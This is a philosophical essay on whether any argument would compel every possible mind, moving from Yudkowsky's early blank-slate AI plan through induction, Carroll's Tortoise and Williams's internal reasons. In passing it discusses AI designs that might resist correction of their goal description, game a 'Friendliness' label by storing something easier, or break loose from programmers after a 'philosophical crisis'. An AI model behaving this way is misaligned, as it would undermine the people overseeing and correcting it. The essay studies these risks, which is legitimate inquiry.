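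An agent can sometimes serve its current goals better by changing them. Bostrom notes that an agent might lose valuable deals if nobody trusts it to keep its word, so it could adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let others check that it has done so. An agent might also start with a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Häggström imagines a more intelligent being that reads the paperclip maximizer's source code and orders it to care about ecosystems. If this being could destroy every paperclip factory on Earth, obeying might lead to more paperclips than refusing. The maximizer would then change its goal because of the threat, and the value of ecosystems would play no part in its decision.

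Gandhi's refusal explains why an agent would want to keep its goal, but the agent might still lose it over many rounds of rewriting its own code. According to Yudkowsky, by early 2017 researchers had specified agents that could reason about themselves and keep whatever goal they started with. The time these agents needed grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they reasoned about. For scale, 2^(2^*n*) passes the number of atoms in the observable universe when *n* reaches 9. Yudkowsky also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a significant probability that only some goals would be stable in powerful AIs with realistic resources. The unstable goals might include the human-friendly ones, which would weaken the hope that reflection makes an AI good.

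People often behave less like Gandhi. Bostrom observes that we seem happy to let our values drift, and that someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one while expecting to love it. We have no single utility function to consult in such decisions, and an AI without one might also be open to arguments about what to want. The Gandhi example shows how a capable agent could reflect on its goal and keep it, even when the goal is to make paperclips, but it gives us no reason to think that every capable AI would do so.

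### Which minds count

Whether every argument has a dissenter depends on what we count as a mind. If we include any physical system that takes in words and gives out answers, then every argument has one, because the grey man counts, and so does a tape recorder that plays "no" after every argument. Some readers of *No Universally Compelling Arguments* complained that Yudkowsky was using "mind" in something like this sense. One of them wanted to keep the word for a program that controls an agent and achieves goals in the real world. Under that definition, the dissenter must be something like the paperclip maximizer. The formulas and the oracle argument make a strong case that such a dissenter could exist, but they don't prove it.

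We could also count only minds whose beliefs and intentions are consistent. Some Kantians think a paperclip maximizer would fail this test. Showing this would be a real discovery, because the test doesn't mention morality. But if we simply define a mind as something that responds to moral reasons, we learn nothing about what a powerful machine might do, just as with the richer sense of "rational". In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky complains of people who say that anything that disagrees with them is "by definition" not a mind.

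## Whether logic and science are in the same position

A possible mind can reject a proof in geometry as easily as an argument about cruelty. If morality is arbitrary because each moral argument is rejected by some possible mind, then geometry and physics seem to be arbitrary too, which few people would accept.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

Lewis Carroll, who wrote *Alice in Wonderland*, was also a mathematician. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), imagines a Tortoise that won't accept the conclusion of a short proof. The proof comes from Euclid:

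- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) These two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So these two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't accept that Z must be true if they are. It challenges Achilles to force it, by logic alone, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant one more premise:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

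The Tortoise grants C as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook. Achilles now expects it to accept Z, but his proof has changed. It used to go from A and B to Z, and now it goes from A, B and C to Z. The Tortoise can accept all three premises and still doubt that Z follows from them, so Achilles adds another:

- (D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

Achilles says that Logic would now take the Tortoise by the throat and force it to accept Z. The Tortoise replies that anything Logic is good enough to tell it is worth writing down, so they add premise E. When the narrator passes the spot some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

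Achilles goes wrong when he agrees to write down the step from A and B to Z as a premise. Inferring Z is something a reasoner does, and writing the step down only adds another statement to reason from. Somebody still has to do the reasoning, and a Tortoise that won't infer anything from two premises has no more reason to infer something from three.

*What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017) reports that nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, though it is now a classic in the philosophy of logic. Some readers take it to show that no logical inference can be justified. Yudkowsky, in *Created Already In Motion* (2008), draws a different lesson. He says the Tortoise lacks a "dynamic", meaning something a mind does rather than something it stores. The missing dynamic is adding Y to its beliefs whenever they include X and "if X, then Y", a rule logicians call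 modus ponens. A rock also lacks this dynamic, so carving premises into it would never produce a conclusion. A mind must therefore be "created already in motion" before any argument can move it. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, similarly held that learning to infer is "learning to do something".

One reader objected that the regress would start again, because the mind would need a second dynamic to make it run the first, then a third, and so on. The reply was that a dynamic is a process rather than an instruction, so it doesn't need another dynamic to carry it out. Similarly, a cook following a recipe doesn't need a second recipe for following recipes. People have the dynamic, though it works unreliably. Another reader, for example, knew that *aqua* is Latin for water and knew the word "aqueduct", but had not connected the two.

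Yudkowsky then extends the lesson from belief to action, using the made-up word "fuzzle". Suppose a mind believes that a toddler is on the train tracks, and that if a toddler is on the tracks, pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. If it can do modus ponens, it concludes that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. It still won't move unless it has another dynamic that passes any plan it labels "fuzzle" to the part of it that acts. Telling it that acting on fuzzle plans is itself fuzzle only gives it another belief. Proving to it that minds with the missing dynamic are more fuzzle than minds without it would help only if it were already disposed to rewrite itself into whatever is more fuzzle.

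"Fuzzle" is meant to suggest "morally right", and one commenter complained that the word fits anything a mind chooses to do. The complaint is fair, but it also shows how the two dynamics differ. Any mind that plans needs some way of turning its conclusions into action, and the paperclip maximizer does this by acting on plans labelled "most paperclips".

### Five balls from a barrel

Science needs induction as well as modus ponens. Induction is the expectation that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones, and Hume pointed out that no deduction justifies it. Every raven observed so far could be black and the next one white. Induction has worked well up to now, but concluding from this that it will keep working uses induction again.

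In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky gives a numerical example. Someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, and two minds estimate the chance that the next ball will be red. The first uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives red a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* red balls and *N* white ones. Here that is (4 + 1)/(4 + 1 + 2) = 5/7, or about 71%.

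Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the formula with a billiard table. You roll a ball that is equally likely to stop anywhere between the left and right edges. You then roll five more the same way, and four stop to the left of the first ball and one to the right. The six balls divide the width of the table into seven gaps. If you know only the order of the balls, the next one is equally likely to land in any gap, and five of the seven are to the left of the first ball. "Left" corresponds to "red", and the position of the first ball corresponds to the unknown proportion of red balls. The rule therefore assumes that this proportion is fixed and that every possible value was equally likely at the start.

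The second mind gives red a probability of 2/7. It might know that the barrel started with six red and six white balls and that nobody puts balls back, in which case two of the seven remaining balls are red. Both minds gave red a 50% chance on the first draw, and both follow Bayes's theorem, but the draws moved their estimates in opposite directions because they started with different beliefs about the barrel, which statisticians call priors.

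Someone who watched the barrel being filled could settle that disagreement. A stranger mind would expect the opposite of what Laplace's rule predicts, in every barrel and in everything else. It always swaps the rule's two probabilities, so it too gives 2/7 here. *Priors as Mathematical Objects* shows how to turn any rule for predicting the next ball into a prior over whole sequences, by multiplying its probabilities for each draw. If the four red balls came first, Laplace's rule gives the sequence a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 1/6 = 1/30. The opposite rule gives it 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 × 5/6 = 1/144. Each rule's probabilities for the 32 possible sequences add up to 1, so neither mind breaks the laws of probability.

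Laplace's rule gave nearly five times as much probability to what happened as the contrary mind's rule did. The contrary mind would agree if you pointed this out, but it would then expect its own rule to do better next time because that rule has the worse record. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky imagines such beings replying "Because it's never worked for us before!" when asked why they keep using priors that never work.

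Most disagreements among scientists are milder. Suppose a third mind strongly suspects that red balls are rare, as if it had already seen ten white ones before the first draw. A fourth thinks every sequence of colours is equally likely. Yudkowsky, in *Inductive prior*, notes that a mind of this last kind would still give heads a 50% chance after seeing a coin land heads thirty times in a row. If the barrel is too big to run out, the four minds would give these probabilities for red:

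| Mind | After 4 red and 1 white | After 4,000 red and 1,000 white |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses Laplace's rule | 71% | 80% |
| Suspects that red is rare | 29% | 80% |
| Uses the opposite of Laplace's rule | 29% | 20% |
| Thinks every sequence equally likely | 50% | 50% |

The suspicious mind and the contrary one look almost the same after five balls, but after five thousand the suspicious mind agrees with Laplace's rule and the contrary one is further from it than ever. Evidence leads minds to agree only if their priors let them learn from it in roughly the same way.

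An argument without premises doesn't seem able to tell us which prior to have. *Justifying Induction* observes that a universal hypothesis about a barrel, such as "all the balls are red", becomes more probable with each red ball drawn, for any mind that gave it some chance to begin with. But "the first hundred balls are red and the rest are white" gains just as much from each of the first hundred red balls, so we still need a reason to favour one over the other. Laplace's rule isn't a neutral starting point either. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains that the rule gives zero probability to the claim that every future case will fit the pattern, however many past cases have. The philosopher of science John Norton argues that we aren't entitled to any probabilities by default and need background facts to warrant them. But someone who has never seen a barrel before has to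 get those facts by induction.

Yudkowsky answers by examining his own reasoning with the best reasoning he has, and he doesn't claim that this argument is free of premises. He finds that induction has worked, and that natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains with the opposite habit. He admits that this is a loop, but he thinks it differs from ordinary circular logic. A sheet of paper might say that everything written on it is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. Nothing connects the paper to any helium, so the weight could be right only by luck. An evolved brain, however, has a history that could explain why its beliefs tend to match the world. This gives people who already trust induction a good reason to continue, but it wouldn't persuade a mind with the opposite habit. As one reader of *Created Already In Motion* noted, we have to start somewhere, but our starting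 point may be wrong.

### What the comparison proves

The 2013 post *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* uses examples of such minds to defend morality. It replies to someone who assumed that mathematics and science, unlike morality, have universally compelling arguments. If a subject is objective only when its arguments persuade every possible mind, then arithmetic and physics aren't objective. If objectivity doesn't require this, then the existence of a mind that rejects our moral arguments doesn't show that morality is arbitrary.

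Yudkowsky takes the second option. He complains about philosophers who call Bayesian reasoning unscientific because it can't force every possible journal editor to agree. He says the power to persuade all physically possible minds can't be what makes an argument valid or a claim objective.

The comparison with logic and science answers one objection to moral realism but doesn't support realism. A reader suspected the post's defenders of reasoning that since nobody can justify induction or their moral beliefs from nothing, those moral beliefs must be true. A defender replied that he only meant to rebut an argument against realism. He was right to claim no more, because an astrologer could truthfully say that some minds reject arithmetic just as some reject astrology, and that wouldn't support astrology.

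The same defender gave an example that makes the comparison more attractive. If you are about to use a barrel for target practice and learn that a child is hiding in it, you conclude at once that you shouldn't shoot. You take it for granted that harming innocent children is wrong, just as someone who predicts the colour of the next ball takes a prior for granted. In both cases, new information changes the conclusion only because of something the person already accepted.

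### The price of dissent

But rejecting those starting points has very different consequences. Suppose the contrary mind wants paperclips and has two machines for making them. The first has worked on all of its 98 test runs, and the second has jammed on all 98. Laplace's rule gives the first machine a 99% chance of working next time and the second a 1% chance. The contrary mind reverses these numbers and feeds its steel into the second machine, which jams. The jam makes it more confident that the machine will work on the next run. It would do no better if it wanted to cure diseases or feed children, because it would choose the treatments and crops that had always failed.

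Rejecting logic is just as bad for a mind. A reader of the 2013 post imagined a mind that doesn't want to die and knows that a certain drink will kill it, but concludes that it should take the drink. Acting on that conclusion would kill it.

The contrary mind keeps failing by its own standards, but the paperclip maximizer can reject a moral argument without failing by its own. It can use Laplace's rule, choose the machine that works and still take the prisoner's bed.

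This difference won't persuade someone who doubts induction, because we expect the contrary mind to keep failing on the grounds that it has failed so far, and that is an inductive argument. In a universe where patterns reversed as soon as anyone relied on them, the contrary mind might do well and we would fail. Even there, a run of successes would lead it to expect its own method to stop working. But the difference can persuade anyone who already accepts induction, including the paperclip maximizer, which would agree with us about which of the two minds will make more paperclips.

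Rejecting a single scientific conclusion may also do an agent little harm. A paperclip maximizer could be wrong about the colour of a dinosaur forever and make just as many paperclips. Some agents even benefit from an error. One reader quoted the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his job depends on his not understanding it. Another doubted that this could extend to basic principles such as modus ponens, which an agent needs to work out how to keep its job. The doubt seems right, because an agent can tolerate isolated errors but needs sound methods of reasoning for almost any goal.

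### Functioning reasoners

Many readers of the 2013 post replied that a universally compelling proof only ever meant one that would convince anyone who can reason properly, not a rock or a pocket calculator. Another reader warned against defining minds as things that accept our arguments. We can avoid this in the case of science, because we can describe a functioning reasoner without mentioning any particular scientific conclusion or method. One reader suggested a mind that tends to draw true conclusions from many different kinds of evidence. Another suggested anything effective enough in the real world to threaten what we care about. The second test is too loose, since a flu virus passes it but can't learn mathematics. Adding that the agent must get its results by forming beliefs and planning with them excludes both the virus and the contrary mind. We then discover, rather than stipulate,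 that minds of this kind accept modus ponens and induction.

Ethics would need a similar restriction that doesn't mention morality but still excludes every mind that moral arguments don't persuade. Requiring effectiveness wouldn't exclude the paperclip maximizer, which can be as effective as any agent. One participant in the discussion proposed requiring persuadability. He said we don't call people rational if they reject good arguments that don't suit them, and that researchers trying to build a rational AI would be trying to build one that listens. A critic replied that he was using "rational" in two senses, "effective" and "like a human".

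Persuadability also needs a limit, since a mind that could be persuaded by every argument would also be persuaded by arguments for making paperclips. If we limit it to good arguments, we have to say which moral arguments are good, and we then assume what we were trying to show. The most promising remaining candidate is consistency among an agent's beliefs and intentions, which Kantians rely on.

There could still be moral truths without such a restriction. Usefulness helps to explain why capable agents would agree about arithmetic, but it doesn't make arithmetic true. Some theorems about infinite sets may never be useful to anyone, yet they are no more arbitrary than 2 + 2 = 4. A moral realist can likewise say that cruelty is wrong whether or not knowing this helps an agent achieve its goals.

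But someone who follows a proof about triangles only has to believe the conclusion, while a compelling moral argument must also lead to action. If there are moral truths, the paperclip maximizer might learn them as it learns geometry and still lack any mechanism that would make it act on them.

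## What an AI would find if it searched for reasons binding on every agent

In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI that would discover moral truths and act on them, and he thought its designers should keep their own values out of it. In a September 1998 mailing-list message titled *Re: AI Prime Directive*, he defended the rule that nobody should ever let an arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goal into an AI. The writer Damien Broderick had objected that no mortal can know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied that people should try to follow the rule even if they couldn't do it perfectly. He also said, more bluntly, that they should triple-check the reasoning behind any goals, make sure the AI knows it is fallible, and otherwise let it make up its own mind.

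That December, Yudkowsky (1998) argued about the plan with Bostrom. Bostrom thought a sufficiently intelligent machine should be able to recognise good and bad but might not be motivated to act accordingly. He wanted its builders to give it strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky called this exactly the wrong answer. If the builders defined "human" too rigidly, he said, the machine might keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them even to relieve their own boredom. He thought it should look for the correct answers rather than start with a particular set. Bostrom also wanted to make sure the machines would be kind to us, and Yudkowsky replied that making sure of this would be immoral. He believed that sound moral reasoning would bind a superintelligence as it binds us. He admitted that we would have a real problem if it didn't, and that he saw no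 way to find out except by trying.

Yudkowsky's own ambitions followed from this belief. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is to become or create its successors. He also wrote that an AI that started with no goals could reason its way to some. In a September 1999 message, *Dreams of Transcendence*, he said he wanted to serve the ultimate good and hoped it would turn out to include endless growth for every human being.

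### The bet on a meaningful life

When he was younger, Yudkowsky argued for building a superintelligence even if nobody knew what was right. He reconstructed the argument from memory in 2008, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, where he calls his younger self "Eliezer1997". If there is, say, a 40% chance that life has no meaning, every outcome scores 0 in that case, so the possibility adds nothing to the expected utility of any option and we can decide as if life had a meaning. People have failed to agree on what the meaning is, so we need a superintelligence to find it. Anyone who warns that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must think either that this would be right or that nothing is right, in which case building it isn't wrong either.

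The older Yudkowsky points out that the cancelling would work just as well if every outcome scored 100, because the scores only need to be equal. His younger self had thought of utility as a quantity of value inside things, with 0 meaning none.

The argument also leaves out the possibility that something matters and the superintelligence knows this but doesn't care. Suppose we split the remaining 60% equally between a superintelligence that acts on what matters, which we score at 100, and one that doesn't, which we score at −500. The expected utility of building it is now 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × (−500) = −120. If not building it scores 0 in every case, we shouldn't build it. With other numbers, building it might have the higher expected utility, but the dangerous possibility would still count in the comparison.

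Eliezer1997 missed it because he thought "should" meant whatever makes a mind act, so any mind that worked out what it should do would inevitably do it. *That Tiny Note of Discord*, another of the 2008 essays, says the flaw was to equate "universally compelling argument" with "right". He had confused two of the questions about the prison guard, whether the act is wrong and whether its wrongness motivates the guard.

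Yudkowsky abandoned the plan gradually. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) described how to design an AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, which he called a Friendly AI. It presented the discovery of an objective morality, once the purpose of the whole project, as an example of a "philosophical crisis" that might break the AI loose from its programmers. According to a summary of his essay *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, thinking of Friendly AI as a contingency plan gave him a line of retreat, which let him reconsider his views on morality a little at a time. In January 2002, he still recommended the FAQ to a correspondent but called it substantially outdated. By 2008, he listed "Eliezer1996" among the people who had mistakenly hoped that an unconstrained AI would arrive at virtue by itself.

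His change of mind doesn't show that the plan would have failed. To judge whether it would have, we have to work out what the AI would have found.

### Reasons that move every agent

Suppose an AI can predict how any possible agent would respond to any consideration. For each agent *m*, it writes down R(*m*), the set of considerations that would move *m* for their own sake once *m* had learned the facts and thought everything through. (Yudkowsky doesn't use this notation.) If a reason binds every agent only when it moves every agent, the AI should keep the considerations that appear in all of these sets, that is, their intersection.

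For some groups of agents, this works well. *Creating Friendly AI* describes an imaginary planet where Dexters and Sinisters fight in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. "Fewer people would die" is in everyone's set, so the AI could settle the dispute with accident statistics.

The only fact that moves a paperclip maximizer for its own sake is that an act would lead to more paperclips. Including this agent therefore removes "fewer people would die" from the intersection, the set of reasons that every agent shares. A paperclip minimizer, which wants as few paperclips as possible, treats the maximizer's one reason for an act as a reason against it. The two agents share no reasons, so the intersection is empty, and adding more agents can't put anything back. A single mind that wanted nothing would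 also empty it. We might refuse to call such a mind an agent, since it has no basis for choosing one action over another, but the maximizer and the minimizer would still leave the intersection empty.

The two do want some of the same means, such as electricity, which one would use to bend wire and the other to melt it. Each would also be moved by learning that an act would best serve its own goals. This may be the one consideration that moves every agent, but it favors opposite acts for these two and gives no guidance to an AI whose only goal is to find a goal. Kantians think that more than this follows from being an agent, and if they are right, the intersection isn't empty after all.

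Someone who insists that a valid moral argument must persuade everyone could accept that the search finds nothing and conclude that no moral argument is valid. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* calls this position self-defeating, because its conclusion wouldn't change the paperclip maximizer's behaviour either. That charge doesn't hold if the person requires only moral arguments to persuade everyone, and not claims about which arguments are valid. But the objection does show that giving up on morality wouldn't help us deal with the maximizer.

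### Reasons that move at least one agent

The AI could relax its standard and keep every consideration that moves at least one agent, but then it would have too many reasons instead of too few. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* comes close to stating both results. It uses the number of possible minds to suggest that every argument fails to move some mind and that even a terrible argument moves some other mind. It counts only minds of up to a trillion bits each, and without that limit the list of considerations would never end.

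The list's length is a problem only because its items conflict. The fact that an act would lead to more paperclips appears both as a reason for the act and as a reason against it. The prisoner's suffering appears as a reason to leave the blanket and, because of agents like the guard, as a reason to take it. The AI can therefore find reasons both for and against anything it considers doing, and designers who wanted opposite answers could each find theirs on the list.

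### Weighing the agents

If both lists are useless, the AI might try a compromise by letting every agent score the outcomes, multiplying each agent's scores by a weight, and adding up the results. Suppose the only agents are the maximizer and the minimizer, each with a weight of 1/2, and the question is whether to run a paperclip factory.

| | Factory runs | Factory stays shut |
| --- | --- | --- |
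| Maximizer's score | 10 | 0 |
| Minimizer's score | −10 | 0 |
| Weighted total | 0 | 0 |

The AI is indifferent. Adding agents won't change this as long as each comes with an opposite whose scores are reversed, because each pair adds 0 to every outcome's score. If the maximizer had a weight of 0.6 and the minimizer 0.4, running the factory would score 2, and the AI would start making paperclips entirely because of the weights.

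Even equal weights aren't fully neutral, because the total depends on how each agent's scores are scaled. An agent makes the same choices if we multiply all its scores by 3, so we could write the minimizer's scores as −30 and 0. The weighted total for running the factory would then be −10, and the AI would keep it shut. Before the AI can add the scores, someone has to decide how many of one agent's points equal one of another's. And if there are infinitely many possible agents, they can't all have equal weights that add up to 1.

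AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, can spread weight over infinitely many explanations because it halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit in the program that expresses it. The AI could weight agents the same way. Suppose the maximizer takes 100 bits to specify in some programming language, and the minimizer takes one more bit because it is the same program with its scores reversed. The minimizer then gets half the maximizer's weight. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, running the factory scores 10 × 2/3 − 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3. But in another language, minimizing might be the default and the maximizer might need the extra bit, in which case the factory scores about −3.3. The two agents no longer cancel exactly, but whether the result favours paperclips depends on the choice of language.

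The choice of language can matter only so much. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing languages adds at most the length of the translator to any description. This reassures people who use simplicity to make predictions, because enough evidence will outweigh a fixed difference at the start, as it did for two of the minds drawing balls from the barrel. But the AI has no such evidence to correct its weights on goals. It could learn everything about paperclips and still not learn whether the maximizer deserves more weight than the minimizer. It also can't settle the matter by using the simplest language, because it would need a language in which to measure the simplicity of languages.

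The AI could weight agents by how many of them exist. This relies on facts about the world, but anyone could then change which reasons were binding by running a million copies of a paperclip maximizer. Arbital argues that taking a pill that changes what you think is right shouldn't change what is right, and copying software seems no better as a way to change it. The AI could also give more weight to reasonable agents. If "reasonable" means skilled at prediction and planning, a paperclip maximizer and a paperclip minimizer can be equally reasonable. If it means having sensible goals, the AI already needs the theory of what is valuable that it is searching for.

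### What the AI would do next

An AI that found no binding reasons might still act and cause harm. A reader of *No Universally Compelling Arguments* pointed out that doing nothing is just another action, and an AI without values has no reason to prefer it. Suppose the AI controls the floodgates of a dam during a storm. Opening them would flood the farms below, and leaving them closed might burst the dam. If both options score 0, the program still has to select one. In many programming languages, the standard function for picking the highest score returns the first of any that tie, so the AI might flood the farms because a programmer had listed "open" before "close".

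A careful designer would write a rule for this situation in advance. The same reader suggested that an AI with no values should work on becoming better at thinking about morality, since this would help it achieve almost any goal it might later adopt, but also saw that such an AI might decide to turn people into more efficient brains. The suggestion is reasonable advice for a person, whose other values rule that out. An AI with only this rule would be pursuing a goal its designer had chosen, and could do so as single-mindedly as a paperclip maximizer pursues paperclips.

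Richard Hollerith, whom Yudkowsky had tentatively listed among the people hoping for a free AI, conceded the point in the same discussion. He wrote that it is foolish to launch an AI expecting it to figure out morality afterwards, because its creators can't avoid making a real moral choice. Leaving the goal blank is one such choice.

### Where the standard comes from

Another reader suggested a milder plan, in which programmers would teach the AI what people think is right and wrong and let it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would run to make that judgment, and where the code would come from. A third reader noted that the easiest method is to count opinions and side with the majority. A programmer could also tell the AI to look for contradictions in people's views, or to favour views that survive long reflection. These methods can give different answers, and the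 AI can't choose among them without a standard for choosing. Arbital describes an imaginary case in which the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence and tell it to promote their idea of virtue, including a glorious death in battle. A Greek AI that sided with the majority would probably have promoted the same idea.

*Creating Friendly AI* shows how far a designer can leave open the question of what an AI should pursue. An AI designed to pursue whatever it has stored under the label "Friendliness" could succeed by storing something easier there. Giving it a fixed description of Friendliness would prevent this, but the AI would then resist attempts to correct mistakes in the description. Yudkowsky preferred a design in which the AI treats its description as a guess about something outside itself. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of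 being correct, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. The AI has a reason to keep learning, because a better description would raise that figure.

To learn, an AI has to know what counts as evidence. In Yudkowsky's design, the main evidence is what the programmers say, including their statements that they are reliable. He thought this circularity was harmless if the programmers really were reliable. But he noted that an AI with independent grounds for suspicion would realise that untrustworthy programmers would say the same thing, so no assurance from them could remove its doubt. An AI looking for reasons that bind every agent would also need to start with some idea of what would show that a reason was binding. It might start with the idea that a binding reason moves every agent, or that it survives reflection, and its findings would depend on which idea it started with.

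The hope for an AI free of anyone's assumptions may come from thinking about impartial judges. We don't let a judge try her own brother's case, because her interest in the result might sway her. A stranger to the family judges better because he lacks that bias, but he still relies on knowing the law, expecting witnesses' memories to fade, and thinking a confession under torture is worth little. If we removed everything that could sway him, we would remove these too, and he couldn't reach any verdict.

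Yudkowsky calls the imagined end of this process an "ideal philosophy student of perfect emptiness". If we remove the AI's goals, it can still predict what will happen to the dam, but it can't rank the outcomes. Without its priors, it can't learn anything from the water level. Without modus ponens, it can know that the gates are closed, and that the water will rise if they are, but it can't conclude that the water will rise. If we remove everything, we are left with Yudkowsky's rock, which is neutral only because it can't consider either side's arguments.

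The same thing would happen to a person who tried to start again without the values evolution gave her. *Could Anything Be Right?*, also from 2008, observes that she would have to throw away her whole brain, including the intuitions that made her think evolution was a poor source of morality. She can still criticise her values one at a time, using the others. An AI could do this too, if it started with some values.

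The FAQ's blank-slate AI wasn't really blank, then. If it reasons, "Some goal may be the right one, so I should find out which," it will act on this only if it is already disposed to look for the right goal and to pursue it when found. Someone has to build or train this disposition into the AI.

### Binding without moving

The strongest objection to this argument is that the AI looked for the wrong thing. It kept, counted or weighted considerations according to which agents they moved, but a moral realist can say that a normative reason binds the guard even though it doesn't move him. Bostrom allowed for this in 1998, when he distinguished recognising what is good from being motivated by it. Arbital likewise gives up the idea that a valid moral argument must be able to persuade everyone, but still holds that there is a fact about what is right.

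The objection is serious because some possible mind also rejects 2 + 2 = 4, and we would tell an AI to check that sum by counting, not by taking a poll. A realist who says the same about morality has to explain what method, comparable to counting, the AI should use to check moral claims.

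## Reasons that might hold for every agent without moving it

Bernard Williams argued in 1979 that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from motives he already has. A realist has to reject this argument to say that the prison guard has a reason to leave the blanket even though nothing in him responds to that reason.

### Petrol and tonic

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. If he mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain what he did, and he acted rationally given that belief. But it would be odd to say he had a reason to drink petrol. Williams concludes that a desire gives someone no reason to act if it rests on a false belief, or if he is wrong about what would satisfy it. People can also have reasons they don't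 know about. This man presumably wants to stay alive, so he has a reason to put the bottle down.

Williams takes a broad view of both motives and deliberation. A person's motives include loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects, and they needn't be selfish. Deliberation can mean finding the means to an end, as when the host of the fish dinner plans his trip to the shop. It can also mean working out what would count as an enjoyable evening, or picturing the evening so vividly that he no longer wants to host it.

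Even so, sound deliberation would not move everyone. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and sound deliberation from what he cares about would not lead him to enlist. If his family know this and still insist that there is a reason for him to enlist, they mean an external reason.

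Suppose Owen's family is right that he has a reason to enlist. A reason has to be something a person could act on, so it has to be able to explain an action. The fact that Owen has this reason can't by itself explain his enlisting, because it would be a fact even if he had no inclination to enlist. His coming to believe it might explain it. But his family could produce that belief with a stirring speech, and a defender of external reasons needs Owen to reach the belief, and the new motive that comes with it, by deliberating correctly. Williams replies that deliberation needs a motive to start from. If one of Owen's present motives leads to enlisting, he already had an internal reason, and if none does, correct deliberation can't give him the new motive.

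Someone might answer that rational people are disposed to do whatever they believe they have reason to do, so Owen only needs to believe that he has reason to enlist. Williams asks what Owen would then be believing. If he believes that rational deliberation would lead him to enlist, we still don't know how that could be true.

Williams accepts that we can tell the guard he is cruel, or that the world would be nicer if he were different. Williams objects only when we add that the guard is irrational. He calls that charge "bluff" once we admit that nothing in the guard's own motives supports it.

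The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a weak point in the standard version of the argument, which assumes that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it, at least under suitable conditions. Many defenders of external reasons deny this. They can say that the guard's indifference to suffering is itself a failure to deliberate well. Williams can't rule this out by drawing a sharp line around sound deliberation, since he says no such line separates rational thought from "inspiration and conversion". This vagueness leaves some hope that imagination would change a human guard's mind, but there is no such vagueness in the paperclip maximizer's case. On Williams's view, the maximizer has a reason to leave the prisoner's bed alone only when taking it would mean fewer paperclips.

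The philosopher Michael Smith hoped to tie reasons to motivation and still have the same reasons apply to everyone. He thought all agents would end up with the same desires if they knew all the facts and resolved the conflicts among their desires. Richard Joyce replied that the desires an agent ends up with depend on the ones it starts with. The paperclip maximizer and the paperclip minimizer support Joyce's reply, because each has only one desire and so has no conflict to resolve.

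Williams's view also conflicts with two beliefs that most people hold: that some acts are wrong for anyone, whatever they want, and that if an act is wrong for you, you have a reason not to do it. Together these imply that the guard has a reason to leave the blanket, which Williams denies. Philippa Foot rejected the second belief, so that the guard could act wrongly and have no reason to stop. Gilbert Harman rejected the first, holding that whether an act is wrong depends on the agent. J. L. Mackie concluded that moral claims are false because they presuppose external reasons and there are none. Many philosophers keep both beliefs and reject Williams's view.

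### Pain on Tuesdays

Derek Parfit was among those who rejected it. According to *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a collection of essays by his critics, he held that there are objective truths about what we have reason to believe, want and do, and that nothing would matter if there weren't. His best-known example isn't about morality, so it is harder to dismiss as moralising.

Parfit imagines a man who cares about pleasure and pain throughout his future, except on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. But on Monday, he would choose an operation without anaesthetic the next day over a pinprick on Wednesday. He knows that he will be the one in agony, and he has no false beliefs about Tuesdays. Parfit thinks that his preference is irrational, because the agony gives him a reason to avoid it whether or not he cares on Monday.

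Sharon Street wrote a defence of this man in 2009. According to Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguishes two versions of the story. In the first, the man's preferences flip at midnight, so on Monday he schedules the agony and on Tuesday he tries to cancel it, almost as if a different person had taken over his body. In the second, he stays indifferent during Tuesday and may lie there calmly, like a monk walking on hot coals. Then it isn't clear that he suffers in the ordinary way, or that his preference is so foolish.

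Chappell objects that in the calm version, the man's preference might track a difference in how pain feels rather than the day of the week itself. In a dungeon with no calendar, the man, whom Chappell names Indy, could notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it must be Tuesday. To remove the difference in how pain feels, Chappell offers Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that controls his experiences. The Tuesday session gives him intense suffering and a false belief that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself. The Wednesday session gives him moderate suffering. If Indy picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he picks Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

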